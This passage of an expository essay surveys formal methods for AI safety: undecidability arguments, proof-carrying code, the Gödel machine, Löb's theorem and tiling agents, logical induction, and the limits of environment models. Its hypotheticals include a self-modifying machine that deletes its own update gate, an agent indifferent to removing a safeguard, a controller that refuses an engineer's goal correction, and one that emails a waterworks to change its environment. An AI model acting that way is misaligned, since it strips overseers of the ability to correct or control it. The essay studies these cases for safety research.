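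Two papers make stronger claims. One is by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), who argue from Turing's work and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, is a peer-reviewed article in *PNAS Nexus*. The other is Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, a paper in a philosophy archive, which defines complete control as full prediction plus obedience in every possible scenario and argues that nobody can achieve it. But safety does not require full prediction. A programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict which moves it will make.

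*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the most sweeping version of the argument. Its static half uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide safety for all fixed systems. Its dynamic half represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe (and meets some technical conditions), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. This result also applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property "keeps its safety status when modified". Gumbau Mezquita infers that continued safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

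The theorem is correct but does not support the inference. Suppose "safe" means "gives an answer to every input", and each new program compares the old program's answer to the current input with its answer to the input 0. If the two match, the new program gives that answer plus one; if they differ, it runs forever. This rule makes many safe programs unsafe, so the theorem applies to it. But if the first program always answers 0, the next always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input. A more practical example is the water tank's controller, which can keep changing its switching level within the safe range.

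### "All programs" and "this program"

Both halves of that argument, and the strong reading of Alfonseca and colleagues, rest on the same error. Every procedure that tries to judge all programs gets some program wrong, but it does not follow that there is one program they all get wrong. The fact that no algorithm decides safety for every program therefore does not imply that a particular program has no safety proof.

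*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a non-peer-reviewed reply from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The program is entirely predictable despite Rice's theorem. The reply compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every statement.

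A sceptic could answer that such programs are easy only because they do nothing interesting. But the easy part of a program can enclose a difficult part. Suppose a waterworks uses an AI planner to choose how much of a chemical to add each minute, and the program around the planner works like this:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Run the planner for at most one second. If it returns a number, call that number r; otherwise let r be 0.
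3. If r is below 0, change it to 0. If r is above 10, change it to 10.
4. Add r litres and increase the counter by one.
5. Wait for the next minute. If the counter is below 1,440, go back to step 2; otherwise stop.

The proof must show that the program never adds more than 10 litres at a time and stops after 1,440 doses. Step 3 leaves r between 0 and 10, and step 4 always comes immediately after it. The counter goes up by one each round, and no round can last forever. This proof does not depend on how the planner works.

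The planner could therefore be an enormous neural network, the candidate q from the theorem about gates, or the program that Alfonseca and colleagues describe, which runs an arbitrary computation and then requests 1,000 litres. No general method can decide whether such a program would ever make that request, given unlimited time, but if it does, the waterworks adds 10 litres. The proof holds whatever program the planner runs, because the planner cannot perform the harmful operation.

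The proof has the usual limits. It assumes the planner cannot reach the valve or rewrite step 3, which the operating system and hardware must ensure. It also does not show whether 10 litres a minute all day would poison anyone, which is a question about the specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this type of reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change cannot be so restricted. CSER responds that even a very capable AI could be built not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Neither claim is a theorem. Current AI agents write and run their own programs, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view of where the technology is going. The waterworks example shows, though, that provable safety depends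 on whether every harmful action has to pass a check that people know how to write, not on whether the AI runs arbitrary programs. People can write such a check for litres of a chemical, but nobody yet knows how to write one for advice to a government or for code that will run on other people's computers.

### Letting the producer supply the proof

People can use the same distinction to design a gate for untrusted programs. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a way to run such programs safely. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program there sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer runs the program only if a checker on it confirms that the proof is valid and is about that program.

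Undecidability does not prevent this because the checker only has to determine whether a given text is a valid proof, which is decidable and usually quick. A general safety tool would have to work out for itself whether a program is safe. Finding the proof is harder, but that is the job of the producer, who knows how the program works and can rewrite the program if the proof fails.

An AI that modifies itself, such as the Gödel machine, is the producer of its own updates. Moser and colleagues show that the gate in this design misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length. No computer can list every true improvement, because some updates are improvements only because the program they replace runs forever, and no procedure can identify all such programs. Any sound gate that always finishes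 must also reject the candidate q. Since q behaves well when rejected, the developer loses a useful update, but no one is harmed.

Programmers already accept losses like this. A type checker, the part of a compiler that looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, will usually reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if that line could never run. Programmers seldom mind, because they can rewrite the line. How much a self-improving AI would lose depends on how often its best ideas come in a form that it can prove safe, and computability theory has no answer to that. (Whether the AI can trust its own proof system is a further problem, which arises from Löb's theorem.)

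Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor fit to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor, and so on forever. Proof-carrying code weakens this argument too, because a small proof checker that people have examined can check proofs about systems far more capable than itself, so the chain of supervisors ends with the checker.

### Building only systems that halt

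In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a peer-reviewed article in *Scientific Reports*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also accept Rice's theorem and base design recommendations on it. They argue that because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned once it is built, developers should assemble systems from parts they have proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. They also argue that every system should provably halt.

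An ordinary neural network meets the last condition because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. It may not meet the condition once developers put it in a loop, as they do with agents that decide for themselves when a task is finished. Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or some internal mechanism with the same effect, that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits, so a computer could in principle run the system on each one and judge every output. This makes alignment decidable, though Melo and colleagues stress that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned.

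The fixed input length matters as much as the halting, because it makes the list of cases to check finite. A program that takes any even number from 4 upwards and reports whether it is the sum of two primes will halt on every input, but nobody has proved that it never answers "no", which is Goldbach's conjecture.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal only moves the difficulty. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, but a system that modifies itself might become any other finite system, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Likewise, no algorithm can decide in general whether safety holds across every finite configuration of hardware.

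This objection is right that a certificate for one version does not carry over to the next. But "every finite configuration", like "all programs", covers more cases than an engineer needs to prove safe. The proof has to cover only the configurations that this system can reach, and there are finitely many of these if a fixed memory limit applies to all its successors. Even without such a limit, a particular rule for making successors may have a simple proof, as the program that counts upwards does. Gumbau Mezquita concedes part of this, noting that the theorem about self-modification may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. That restriction rules out some ways of improving.

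### Undecidable, or too expensive to check

The other part of Gumbau Mezquita's objection is stronger. A question can be decidable and still be far beyond any computer. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10 to the power 44 by the preprint's estimate, and a computer could in principle work backwards from the final ones to find the best move in every position. None will ever finish. For verification, the main cases look like this:

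| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does an arbitrary program ever do X? | Undecidable |
| Does an arbitrary program that always halts, but accepts inputs of any length, ever do X? | Undecidable |
| Does a program with a time limit and inputs of L bits ever do X? | Decidable, but may take 2 to the power L runs |
| Is this text a valid proof that this program never does X? | Decidable, and usually quick |

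Strictly speaking, every real computer belongs in the third row. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually halt or repeat a state and then loop forever. The halting problem for physical machines is therefore decidable, though Melo and colleagues point out that the checking computer would have to be much larger than the one it checks.

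The number of cases soon becomes unmanageable, as it did with the camera image. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the relevant limits near 2^80. Even that many cases would take a million computers about 38 years to check, at a billion cases a second each.

Some methods are cleverer than trying every case, but they also have limits. Gumbau Mezquita points out that some safety questions about a single finite system are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all such problems, though nobody has proved it.

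A result of this sort describes the worst cases, which engineers can often avoid. The water tank's proof needs only two cases because someone chose a pump and a rule that keep the reasoning simple. The waterworks program doesn't examine the planner. Better methods and simpler designs can make a slow check practical, but no advance in computing will produce a gate that is sound and complete for all programs. A neural network of fixed size, with inputs of limited length, is not in the undecidable part of the table, so its obstacles are the resources needed for the proof and the difficulty of writing down E and Φ.

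## Whether a system can prove its successors safe

A self-improving system may come to propose changes faster than people can prove anything about them. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would find the proofs itself.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. The first, a problem solver, deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The second, a proof searcher, runs alongside it and looks for rewrites of the machine's software that provably do better. The machine can rewrite all its software, including the proof searcher.

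The searcher works from axioms that the designers write down at the start. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how the contents of memory change from one step to the next;
- the machine's own initial code;
- the environment, meaning which inputs may follow which outputs;
- the rewards and costs, and a utility function u, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life;
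- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory.

The environment axioms can be loose. They might state only that the inputs come from some unknown member of a large set of probability distributions. The machine then runs as follows:

1. The searcher tries out short programs that build proofs line by line. Such a program can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory currently holds. An invalid step therefore cannot get into a proof.
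2. The same program also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof has a particular form, the target theorem. For some time t₁ in the near future, it must state that *u(switch to the candidate at t₁) > u(carry on as before at t₁)*.
4. If it does, and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits for t₁ and hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite everything except a few parts of memory reserved for the hardware.

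"Carry on as before" includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine switches, switching now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. He calls such a change globally optimal, but he compares it only with what this particular searcher would find.

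Consistent axioms never lead to a contradiction, but they can still be false, and the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Suppose a Gödel machine runs the water tank, with an axiom that at most 30 litres a minute arrive and a utility function that rewards saving electricity. It can prove that cutting the pump from 50 litres a minute to 35 saves power and never lets the tank overflow. If 40 litres a minute then arrive, the tank overflows in under an hour and a half. The axiom was just as false before the rewrite, but it did no harm because the old pump setting left enough spare capacity to handle the extra water.

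The target theorem also concerns usefulness, so it ensures safety only as far as u does. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. This deletion would also remove its update gate.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. It is difficult to write true environment axioms for anything much more complicated than a tank, and the search for a proof can take too long. The searcher gives each proof-building program a probability that shrinks with its length, and in phase i it runs only those with a probability of at least 1 in 2^i. Suppose the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, and the shortest program that proves a useful rewrite is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 1 in 64^20, or 1 in 2^120, so the searcher first tries it in phase 120. That phase could take up to 2^120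 steps, or about 42 billion years at a billion billion steps a second. Designers can shorten the search by giving promising programs a higher probability, but only if they know roughly what a useful proof looks like.

Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and adds that humans cannot do much in such cases either. The claim about humans seems wrong, since testing regularly lets programmers improve software without a proof. Later systems that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests for the same reason.

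### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber also considers what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that change useful, taking into account all its effects on later changes. This would be enough if the machine could find such a proof, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes finding one much harder than it seems.

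Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Anyone who trusts T will accept that if T proves φ, then φ is true, whatever φ may be. Löb showed that T itself can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

*if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The derivation needs three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists by their usual names. If T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves it (the rule of necessitation). T knows this rule about itself, so it proves □φ → □□φ (axiom 4). And T knows that it can combine its theorems, so if it proves φ → χ and proves φ, it can tell that it proves χ (axiom K). Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. The following reasoning all takes place inside T:

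1. Gödel's methods provide a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves ψ, then φ".
3. T proves that it proves ψ, by axiom 4. Combining this with step 2, T proves φ.
4. If T proves φ, then φ is true, by the starting assumption. So if T proves ψ, then φ.
5. But step 4 is ψ itself, so T has now proved ψ.
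6. By necessitation, T proves that it has proved ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The same problem affects theories of what people know and believe. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that game theory, computer science and philosophy mostly rely on a handful of standard logics, all of which become inconsistent for an agent that can form sentences like ψ. For example, some include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. With □ read as "the agent knows", Löb's argument derives every sentence from this harmless-looking axiom. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to give up at least one of the principles used in the derivation.

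### Two controllers

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to systems that build their own successors. A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design does not have this property.

Take two controllers for the water tank, A and its proposed successor B. Both use the same theory T, which contains arithmetic and true axioms about the tank, the pump and the inflow. Write safe(b) for the statement "if B carries out action b, the level stays between 20 and 100 cm". B carries out an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe in this sense. A may install B only after finding a proof in T that the level will stay within the limits with B in charge. B runs on a faster chip, so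 A cannot work out in advance everything B will do. A's proof would have to go like this:

1. B's code lets it carry out an action b only after it finds a proof of safe(b) in T.
2. So if B carries out b, T proves safe(b).
3. Whatever T proves is true, so safe(b) is true.
4. B carries out b, so the level stays within the limits.

T can prove the first two steps from B's code. The third step requires T to prove □safe(b) → safe(b) for every action b that B might consider. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for an action only if it already proves that the action is safe.

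One of those actions is to empty the tank. If T proved that this action is safe, and B considered it first, B would find the proof and empty the tank. The level would fall below 20 cm, so T would have proved something false. Since T's axioms are true, this cannot happen. A therefore cannot take step 3 and can never approve B by this route. A also cannot avoid step 3 by proving that B will never find a proof that emptying the tank is safe, because proving that even one statement has no proof in T would prove that T is consistent.

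This is the Löbian obstacle. B is safe, because T's axioms are true and B acts only on what T proves. People can see this, but A cannot prove it, even if B is an exact copy of A. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty in general, because in 2016 the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

The obstacle arises only when A has to approve B before B's proofs exist, on the general ground that B reasons correctly. A controller can approve any successor with a switching level from 30 to 94 cm, because the proof concerns water and pumps and does not refer to what T proves. A can also accept a finished proof from B that some action is safe, because A can check each line and then has a proof of its own, as in proof-carrying code.

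A Gödel machine considering a better proof searcher is in this position. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the searcher's speed is worthwhile. That is plausible if the saving frees time for the problem solver. But if the benefit is finding useful rewrites sooner, the machine has to show that the rewrites it proves useful really are useful, which is step 3 again.

### Successors with weaker theories

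The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₅ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The chain ends at T₀, because a controller that uses T₀ can still run the pump but cannot approve another controller of the same kind.

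The designers could start a billion levels up if they expected a billion changes. They could also start with a theory that trusts every numbered level, but its first successor would have to use a particular level, and each later successor a lower one. The loss of logical strength may matter little for a tank, because the statements that T₅ proves and T₄ does not are mostly about theories like T₄. Still, a design in which every improvement uses up one of a finite number of levels is a strange model of a rational agent, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for something better.

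*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, summarises two earlier constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that it should activate the next, and none falls below a strength fixed at the start. One, by Benja Fallenstein, gives every agent the same theory, with an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

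This is just enough for the tank. Suppose each controller has to prove that the level will stay within the limits for κ more steps. A handles one step itself. B acts only on proofs about κ steps, from which A may conclude that the level is safe for κ − 1 steps under B. Together these make κ steps, so A can approve B, B can approve its own successor by the same argument, and the theory never gets weaker. Because κ could be any number, and any overflow would happen after a finite number of steps, the argument covers the whole future. However, the rule is artificial and works because the designers choose it carefully, and people still have to believe the starting theory without a proof from inside it.

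Agents that trust themselves more freely than this can put off their goal forever. In 2013 Yudkowsky described an agent whose goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each day it may press the button or leave the job to the next day's version, which follows the same rule. Today's version proves that tomorrow's will act only in ways that get the button pressed, so it concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version finds the same proof, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. A deadline would remove it, because the last version before the deadline would have nobody to leave the job to.

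### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

Checking each of the successor's actions in advance would remove some of these difficulties, but the first agent cannot predict those actions, because the point of building a more intelligent successor is that it will find actions its designer would not have found. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2015) studies how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters cleverer than their author. The agent has to rely on abstract facts about its successor, such as "it acts only when it has a proof", and these are useful only if a proof is a reason for belief, which brings back step 3.

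*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as part of a wider problem called robust delegation, in which an initial agent decides exactly what its successor looks like, but the successor will be much more intelligent and must still pursue the initial agent's goals. The paper adds that when an agent is itself part of the world, its future self is just another part of the environment. In verification terms, the successor belongs partly in the environment model E, and E will have a large gap if the system cannot predict its successor.

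### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem applies to proof, but most reasoning is probabilistic. In 2013, the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that an agent might trust itself approximately even if it cannot trust itself fully.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. Philosophers often test beliefs by checking whether they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept but is certain to lose money on. No reasoner with limited time can avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker who has done more mathematics can always win. A logical inductor therefore meets a weaker standard,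 under which no bettor with a reasonably quick strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm trusts its own later beliefs. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability that it gives φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Then, roughly,

*Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) is at least p.*

If φ is the statement "this change is harmless," then the inductor's current probability for φ, given that it will assign φ a probability above 99% after further computation, is about 99%. This is a probabilistic replacement for step 3, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

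The guarantee holds only in the limit, as n grows without bound, and gives no error bound for any particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on any interesting problem. The guarantee covers only beliefs, so a further theory has to explain how an agent should act on them.

### A theorem about agents that leave themselves alone

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) supply part of such a theory in *Understanding Trust*. They define trust as one agent not preferring to modify another, given the chance. A property tiles if an agent with that property is never motivated to change it. They ask when this holds for agents that maximise expected utility, and stress that their results are mathematical sketches.

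The answer depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose an infallible predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once an ordinary agent has seen heads, it would only lose money by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay on heads gains $45 on average, so an ordinary agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which the programmer Wei Dai introduced in 2009, has no such reason, because it always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand and therefore already pays.

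UDT has two versions, and the easier theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent outwardly does and not on how it thinks. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, a robot could pretend to use the soldering iron on its own circuits and then act as if the change had been made. The two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but the problem of trusting a later self doesn't arise for UDT 1.1, because it settles every future action in one huge calculation.

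UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other self presses red, then red is worth $4.50 and green only $1, so it presses red. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule out such cases by assumption, and the paper's second theorem does so by in effect assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

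The third theorem is the main result. A UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, even if it knows only that its later actions will follow the UDT 1.0 rule and cannot say what they will be. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- A self-modification has the same utility as a convincing pretence followed by the same later behaviour.
- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and cannot set off further modifications.
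- The agent knows its own decision rule.
- Its separate choices coordinate.
- It can estimate the value of its best later choice correctly, or at least does not underestimate it.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They consider the limit on self-modifications severe, and expect that later work can relax but not remove it. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it cannot fully learn whether the change was good.

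The theorem also has limited bearing on self-improvement, because a modification in this model only changes which action follows which observation. It cannot make the agent faster or better at reasoning, though that is the main reason to want a self-improving system. Because "does not strictly prefer" allows ties, an agent that is indifferent between keeping and removing a safeguard might remove it.

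A more realistic version would combine UDT with logical induction, but Demski and colleagues describe several obstacles. For example, UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, outlines a related project to find out when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress.

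### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Engineers rely on arithmetic every day without a proof within arithmetic that it is sound. Critics of MIRI's research have argued that an AI could rely on its own reasoning in the same way, accepting a change when ordinary evidence makes it confident enough. Present systems already accept changes on such evidence when the changes pass tests, and Löb's theorem does not affect these systems.

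Defenders replied that ordinary confidence is not enough for very long chains of changes, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave when he asked for a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes. They asked critics to imagine a person who runs as software and edits their own mind a billion times, guided only by human judgment. The person may end up with very different values, or stop functioning. Or they may work out how reliable each edit has to be, realise that they cannot reach that level, and make far fewer edits. Formal proof was the only way defenders knew to get enough confidence in most of the edits.

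The reply holds when each change could irreversibly corrupt the system's goals. It is much weaker if most changes cannot affect the goals, or if somebody can undo the changes. A system that makes a billion small edits to a route planner, isolated from everything else by a barrier, needs extreme confidence in the barrier but very little in the edits. The probabilistic results on self-trust do not help when each change could irreversibly corrupt the goals, because small risks of error still add up over a billion changes.

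A barrier of this kind is the other popular way to avoid the obstacle. The designers write a small top level that nobody, including the system, can modify. It calls an inner program to choose actions, and the system may rewrite the inner program any number of times, provided that each new version comes with a proof that it is safe. Defenders of MIRI's research answered that their own work had started from this idea. They said that if the new inner program itself acts on proofs, the proof of its safety has to include step 3, so the top level will reject nearly all the interesting candidates, not just some safe programs that lack a proof.

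That answer works against a top level that checks only modifications, but not against one that checks every action. In the tank example, B could propose actions and supply a proof of safe(b) for each, and a fixed checker would pass to the pump only the actions whose proofs are valid. A never has to approve B's reasoning in general, so step 3 does not arise inside the system. Weaver similarly lets the second agent think but not act, which turns the problem into the easier one of when an agent may act on another agent's claim that a proof exists. Weaver notes that for a self-modifying machine, this approach could mean restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite.

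The designers still need step 3, but they can justify it from outside T. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but it does not prevent a stronger theory from doing so. Ordinary set theory proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. Designers who accept set theory and the axioms about the tank can therefore prove that every action the checker passes is safe. This one proof covers every version of B, however many there are, so the argument from long chains does not count against this design.

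The top level can never adopt a better logic, a better environment model or a corrected specification unless people replace it by hand. B also has to prove something about every action before taking it, which is easy for a pump but may be infeasible for a business negotiation. As with the waterworks planner, the hardware has to keep B away from the checker and the pump. The Löbian obstacle therefore remains for a system that must replace its own gate without help, as a fully autonomous self-improver eventually would. Developers who are able and willing to keep the gate fixed do not have to solve it first.

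### Preserving a goal and having a safe one

All of these results take the goal as given. Demski and colleagues prove their theorems for any utility function u, including one that rewards serious harm. They distinguish two uses of such results. Trust between an AI and its later versions helps preserve safety properties, while asking when people can justifiably trust an AI helps show which properties are worth preserving.

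The Gödel machine may replace its utility function u only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old, and this rule can protect a flawed goal as well as a good one. Suppose the machine runs the tank with the forgotten inspection hatch at 80 cm, and u rewards keeping the level below 100 cm and running the pump as little as possible. An engineer notices the wet floor and proposes a corrected u with a limit of 80 cm. Under the old u, the change adds pumping and brings no benefit. If the axioms are true, there is therefore no proof in favour of the correction, so the machine keeps the old goal and the floor continues to flood.

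To fix this, the engineer needs the machine to be corrigible, meaning it has no preference for interfering when a person tries to modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as another kind of trust, the AI's trust in people. A system can keep its goal through any number of its own rewrites without being corrigible, and the better it is at keeping its goal, the more harm a mistake in the original specification will do.

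## How much of the world a formal environment model can contain

Every guarantee described so far starts from axioms about the environment. People often object that no axioms could be good enough, because a proof of safety would need a specification that includes the whole environment. That phrase can mean at least four things:

- a complete description of the universe, from which someone with enough computing power could work out everything that will happen;
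- an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real environment can show and usually many that it cannot, as the water tank's model allows any pattern of inflow up to 30 litres a minute;
- a class of hypotheses that contains the truth, so that a system can start out ignorant and learn which hypothesis is right;
- an interface model, which covers only the signals that reach the system's inputs and leave its outputs.

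The objection is correct about complete descriptions of the world, and it also applies to any class of hypotheses that must include one. Engineers routinely write over-approximations and interface models, but they can prove less from these than they could from a complete description.

### Why a complete description is out of reach

The computer that holds an environment model is itself part of the world, which limits how detailed the model can be. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) calculates how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done. A physical system's energy limits how many steps it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can store. A kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 steps per second. The whole universe could have performed at most about 10^120 steps on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. Lloyd generously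 estimated that all the computers built by 2002 had performed about 10^31 steps.

The same figures are also lower bounds on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. Such a computer would have to use every particle in the universe, so nobody could build one from only part of the universe to check an AI system.

A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, and *Embedded Agency* allows that the laws of physics and the state of the Big Bang might fit in a book. But a reasoner who knew both might be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. That would not be enough to verify the property Φ, which is about consequences, such as the water level in a tank an hour from now.

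Even with unlimited computing power, a computer could not correctly answer some questions about the universe it is in. Suppose it displays "yes" or "no" at noon, in a universe that obeys classical physics, so that each state has exactly one past and one future. Let S be the set of states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display showed "yes" at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside S. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in S, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside S, so either answer is wrong.

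Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that every device for predicting, observing or remembering has some yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum effects or limits on computing, and it holds even if someone programs the right answer into the device beforehand. It uses the same method as the candidate program that does the opposite of whatever its gate decides, and it is limited in the same way, since Wolpert also shows that for any single question, some device can answer it. He notes that the general limit often does not matter to people with particular questions in mind. For example, someone who wants to know whether a tank will overflow has little reason to ask what the forecasting computer will display.

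Small errors are a problem for anyone who wants a forecast. Suppose a measurement is uncertain by one part in a billion, and the uncertainty doubles at each step, as it can in chaotic systems. After 10 steps it is about one part in a million, and after 20 about one part in a thousand. After 27 steps it has passed one tenth:

*0.000000001 × 2^27 ≈ 0.13.*

An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten steps. Forecasting a thousand steps ahead with the same accuracy would require measuring the starting state to about one part in 10^302.

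Safety proofs are still possible for systems that keep correcting themselves, even though error growth rules out exact prediction of a chaotic world. The proof about the tank shows that the level stays within a range without predicting the exact level, and the controller takes a new reading every two minutes, so errors have no time to build up. The proof would still work if the float misread the level by up to 30 cm. In the worst case, the pump would start at a true level of 30 cm and lower it to 20 cm, or stay off until just under 90 cm and let it reach 96 cm.

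Physicists also do not know all the laws that a complete description would need. Lloyd points out that no complete quantum theory of gravity exists, and he estimates that the universe's information capacity rises from 10^90 bits to about 10^120 if gravity can also store information. This gap in knowledge is harmless for most engineering, since a pump moves water at the same rate whichever theory of quantum gravity is right. It would matter more for a system that could discover new physics, because the system might use effects that its designers' model leaves out.

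People and other AI systems are harder to describe than pumps because they react to the system. *Embedded Agency* describes someone trying to map a road's final route while it is being built. The builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give more ordinary examples. A household robot can predict objects fairly well, but the people around it may change their behaviour because of what it did last week. An AI system that manages investments may face traders who have studied its earlier decisions to profit from them.

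A prediction can sometimes be correct even when others react to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each move a third of the time, each can know this about the other and gain nothing by changing. This is called a Nash equilibrium. But as *Embedded Agency* notes, it removes the contradiction by assuming the players already know what the world is like. A system in a new environment would have to learn this.

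Self-improvement adds another difficulty, because an environment model has to include the world's response to each of the system's actions, and a later version of the system may be able to take actions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the tank's controller gains the ability to send e-mail and persuades the waterworks upstream to store water at night and release it all in the morning. The limit of 30 litres a minute came from observing the pipe when the controller could only switch a pump, so it may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed the pipe.

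### The price of leaving things open

The world is too large to describe completely, but a proof does not need a complete description. It needs an environment model that includes everything the real environment might do, and such a model can be very short. The tank's model fits on one line because it only has to limit the inflow to 30 litres a minute. It can leave out why the water arrives, how the weather develops and who controls the tap. Even if a malicious neighbour who knew the controller's program opened and closed the tap at the worst moments, the tank would be safe as long as the inflow stayed within that limit.

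The theorem applies only if the model covers everything that can actually happen, but it can be proved only if the model excludes situations the system cannot handle. These requirements can conflict, as they do for the tank, because its pump removes 50 litres a minute and a cloudburst can send 60 litres a minute down the pipe.

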